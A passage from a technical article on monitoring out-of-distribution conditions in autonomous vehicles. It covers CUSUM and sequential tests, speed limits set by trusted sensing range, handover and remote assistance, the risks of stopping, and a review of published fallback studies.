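These figures are illustrative, not a forecast for a real vehicle. The 56.39% is an average over five simulated corruptions at three severities, and a corrupted frame may be inside the ODD. If corrupted frames are the positives, each corruption needs its own threshold to reach 95%, but a vehicle has to use one threshold for all of them, so the average does not describe a single monitor.

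With the invented costs above, an alarm that is right 8.1% of the time justifies slowing down but not stopping. Even slowing for every alarm would be impractical, because at three frames a second, 495 false alarms in 10,000 frames is about one every seven seconds.

### Waiting for more evidence

Conditions such as fog last for many frames, so a monitor can accumulate evidence before reacting. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

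S_new = max(0, S_old + log(likelihood ratio))

The total rises with evidence that the vehicle has left its operational design domain and falls with evidence that it has not. It cannot fall below zero, because an hour of normal driving would otherwise push it so low that the next alarm would be delayed.

When clean frames are treated as positives, 43.6% of frames outside the ODD are flagged, compared with 5% of those inside. Each flagged frame therefore adds log(8.7), or 2.17, to the running total, and each unflagged frame subtracts 0.52. Outside the ODD, the total rises by an average of 0.65 per frame.

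If frames are independent, an alarm threshold of h gives an average of at least e^h frames between false alarms. At three frames a second, setting h to about 11.6 cuts false alarms from one every seven seconds to at most one every ten hours on average. However, the total then takes about 18 frames, or six seconds, to reach the threshold after the car leaves its operational design domain. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 80 m in that time.

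Researchers have used CUSUM to monitor forecasts of how road users will move. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports detection delays of 3, 5 and 8 samples for three variants, and 14 samples in one example scene. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a separate threshold for each driving mode, which shortened the delay at the same or a lower false alarm rate.

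The vehicle also has to decide when to resume normal driving. A sequential probability ratio test adds up the same log ratios without the floor and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. For an error rate of about 1% in each direction, the limits are 4.6 and −4.6. Inside the ODD, the total falls by 0.39 per frame, so it takes about 12 frames, or four seconds, to reach the lower limit, when the vehicle can resume normal driving.

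Hysteresis is a simpler safeguard. The vehicle might slow down when p rises above 1.4% but speed up again only after p has stayed below 0.5% for several seconds. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) illustrates the need for this with a real-car test at 10 mph (16 km/h), in which detection confidence dropped abruptly during an occlusion. A person was in control, but according to the study, such a drop could make an automated car stop braking partway through.

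These calculations all assume that each frame adds new evidence, but neighbouring frames rarely do. A row of trees that triggers a flag in six consecutive frames adds 13 to the total and causes a false alarm within two seconds. If errors typically persist for ten frames, those ten frames contain about as much evidence as one. Keeping false alarms to one every ten hours would then mean waiting about 48 seconds instead of six.

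Misses are worse when they persist. The monitor misses 56% of corrupted frames, and these may be spread unevenly across drives. If one kind of fog never affects the score, the total never rises, however long the vehicle drives through it.

### Margins and speed

The mildest response is to keep further away from obstacles, or to treat a voxel as filled at a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The controller in *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (2025) allows for errors in the camera's estimate of the road and steers closer to the estimated centreline. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) describes a safety filter that allows for sensor noise and helped a real test vehicle avoid moving obstacles. Wider margins help when an obstacle is slightly misplaced on the map, but not when it is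 missing from the map.

Slowing down helps with both problems, because it gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. If the vehicle trusts its map only up to a distance d, it should be able to stop within that distance:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. For a trusted range of 30 m, a delay of 1 second and braking at 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. The car travels 12 m during the delay and 18 m while braking. Bad visibility often comes with a wet road, and if the car can brake at only 2 m/s², the limit falls to about 33 km/h. The formula assumes a stationary obstacle, so an oncoming car requires more distance.

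The one-second delay does not include the time the monitor takes to detect the problem. Cheng and colleagues point out that a vehicle keeps moving between a perception error and its detection. A car at 50 km/h needs 38 m to stop under the original assumptions. If fog cuts the trusted range to 30 m and CUSUM takes six seconds to respond, the car will be going too fast to stop within that range during those six seconds.

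The trusted range has to come from tests. Engineers could record how often the network misses obstacles at each distance for a given uncertainty score, then end the trusted range where misses become too frequent. A separate range for each direction would be more useful, but only if the score reliably shows where the faults are.

### Asking a person

A handover is possible only if someone in the vehicle is ready to drive. Slowing down first makes the handover easier. If the driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 100 km/h covers 278 m in that time, but a car at 43 km/h (12 m/s) covers 120 m. Handover requests also have to be rare, because drivers who get many false ones may start to ignore them.

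A vehicle without a driver can contact a remote operator. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviews incidents in which robotaxis stopped in bad places, and recommends more use of remote guidance, in which a person helps the vehicle plan its way out. The paper also notes that contacting an operator takes time and can add to the work of emergency crews. Remote help is probably best for scenes that are clearly visible but hard to interpret, such as a police officer directing traffic, and less useful in fog, where the operator sees the same poor images as the network.

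### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping can cause a crash. Suppose an automated car stops in its lane in fog, and a driver approaching from behind at 72 km/h first sees it from 30 m away. With a one-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², the driver hits it at about 64 km/h. If the automated car were still moving at 43 km/h, the same driver would avoid it with about 14 m to spare. In fog like this, driving slowly to a safe place may be much safer than stopping immediately, provided the vehicle can still perceive its surroundings well enough to do so.

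Vehicles also tend to stop at the same time in bad weather. Tandon and colleagues describe several robotaxis in Austin that stopped because of severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once and blocked narrow streets. The cost rule treats each vehicle separately, but twenty cars stopping on one street can do more than twenty times the harm of one, especially if an ambulance needs to get through.

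*AutoAgent0* (2026), a control system for automated driving, uses emergency braking only if it cannot find a recovery path that passes its safety checks. It resumes normal driving when an ordinary plan passes the checks again. Emergency braking does not have to pass them, so it is always available, but it is less certain to be safe than a checked path.

The vehicle also needs to have a safe response available before the alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that always keeps a backup plan independent of the camera. When a simulated drone lost its vision during a landing, this controller aborted the landing and flew the drone away, while a controller without a backup plan crashed. A car could follow the same principle by entering a junction only if it could still clear the junction after losing its cameras.

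### Tests in moving vehicles

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to use an occupancy network's uncertainty to trigger a fallback, either on a road or in a closed-loop simulation, where the vehicle's reaction changes its later sensor input. The closest studies use other kinds of uncertainty.

In their main test, which is the most encouraging, Sinha and colleagues simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre of a runway. They trained its network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, then added darkness, rain and snow to the simulation. A second network had learned to compress and rebuild the clear-morning images. When it rebuilt a new image badly, the system treated the image as unfamiliar and braked the aircraft to a stop.

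The alarm threshold was set using 100 runs and tested on 900. With an accepted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. However, the 100 runs had the same mix of weather as the test runs, and a vehicle entering unknown conditions would not have matching runs from which to set its threshold. Stopping on an empty runway is also much safer than stopping in traffic, and the controller cannot return to normal operation.

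Results for simulated road driving are more mixed. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a rule that brakes when a driving network's proposed speeds vary too much. On a set of long routes, collisions with vehicles fell from 1.1 to 1.02 per kilometre, but more runs timed out and the overall driving score did not improve. On another set of routes, driving up to 1 km/h slower raised the score about as much as the rule did, but with more timeouts. The rule therefore seems to brake at better moments than a general slowdown, but the benefit is small.

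A fallback can also prevent nearly all progress. Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, measured a planner's uncertainty about which direction to take and compared two responses. One replaced the planned path with a preset safe one when uncertainty was high. The other made a small adjustment to the planner's weights to reduce its uncertainty:

| Response | No at-fault collision | Progress | Overall score |
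|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 86.5% | 90.3% |
| Preset safe path | 99.7% | 8.2% | 64.2% |
| Adjusted planner | 99.5% | 85.9% | 92.6% |

The adjusted planner was almost as safe as the preset path and kept nearly all of its progress. The test covers only four seconds at a time and is not closed-loop, so it cannot show what happens after a vehicle stops.

Sima and colleagues also found that the uncertainty identified 62.8% of failures. Together with the published accuracy of 73.6%, this implies that about a third of the alarms were correct and that about 30% of frames triggered one. That is too few to explain the fall in progress to 8.2%, so the preset path must have replaced the plan much more often in the driving test.

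Uncertainty can give early warning of failures in simple simulations. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, monitored a lane-keeping network that drove at 30 mph (48 km/h). They took the highest uncertainty in each short time window and set the warning threshold using normal driving. An ensemble of five networks predicted 94% of failures on average, and 78% of its warnings were correct. The best version of Monte Carlo dropout predicted 92% of failures, but only 37% of its warnings were correct.

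In moderate rain, fog and snow, the ensemble predicted every failure one second ahead but only 70% of them three seconds ahead. Grewal and colleagues consider three seconds enough to avoid a failure at this speed, but they did not test a fallback. Their data contained 265 failures and only three simulations of normal driving, so a much smaller share of warnings would probably be correct on ordinary roads.

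In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025), a driving agent learned by trial and error to use information about its own perception quality. It drove slowly when its perception was poor and moved closer to the car ahead when its perception recovered. But when tested with the kind of disturbance it had trained on, it completed its task in only a third of the trials.

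In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a self-driving racing car reduced its wheel speed when its image classifier was uncertain. It slowed or stopped when cones had fallen over or stood in random places, and returned to full speed when the classifier's confidence recovered. This shows that perception uncertainty can control a real car's speed, although the test was on a track, where a needless stop does not block traffic.

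In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026), an off-road vehicle drove 3.3 km in less than nine minutes, choosing its speed based on uncertainty about its motion, not its perception. At a creek, LiDAR reflections from the water added a nonexistent deep ditch to its map. This mapping error, rather than a perception uncertainty score, made the vehicle stop and reverse.
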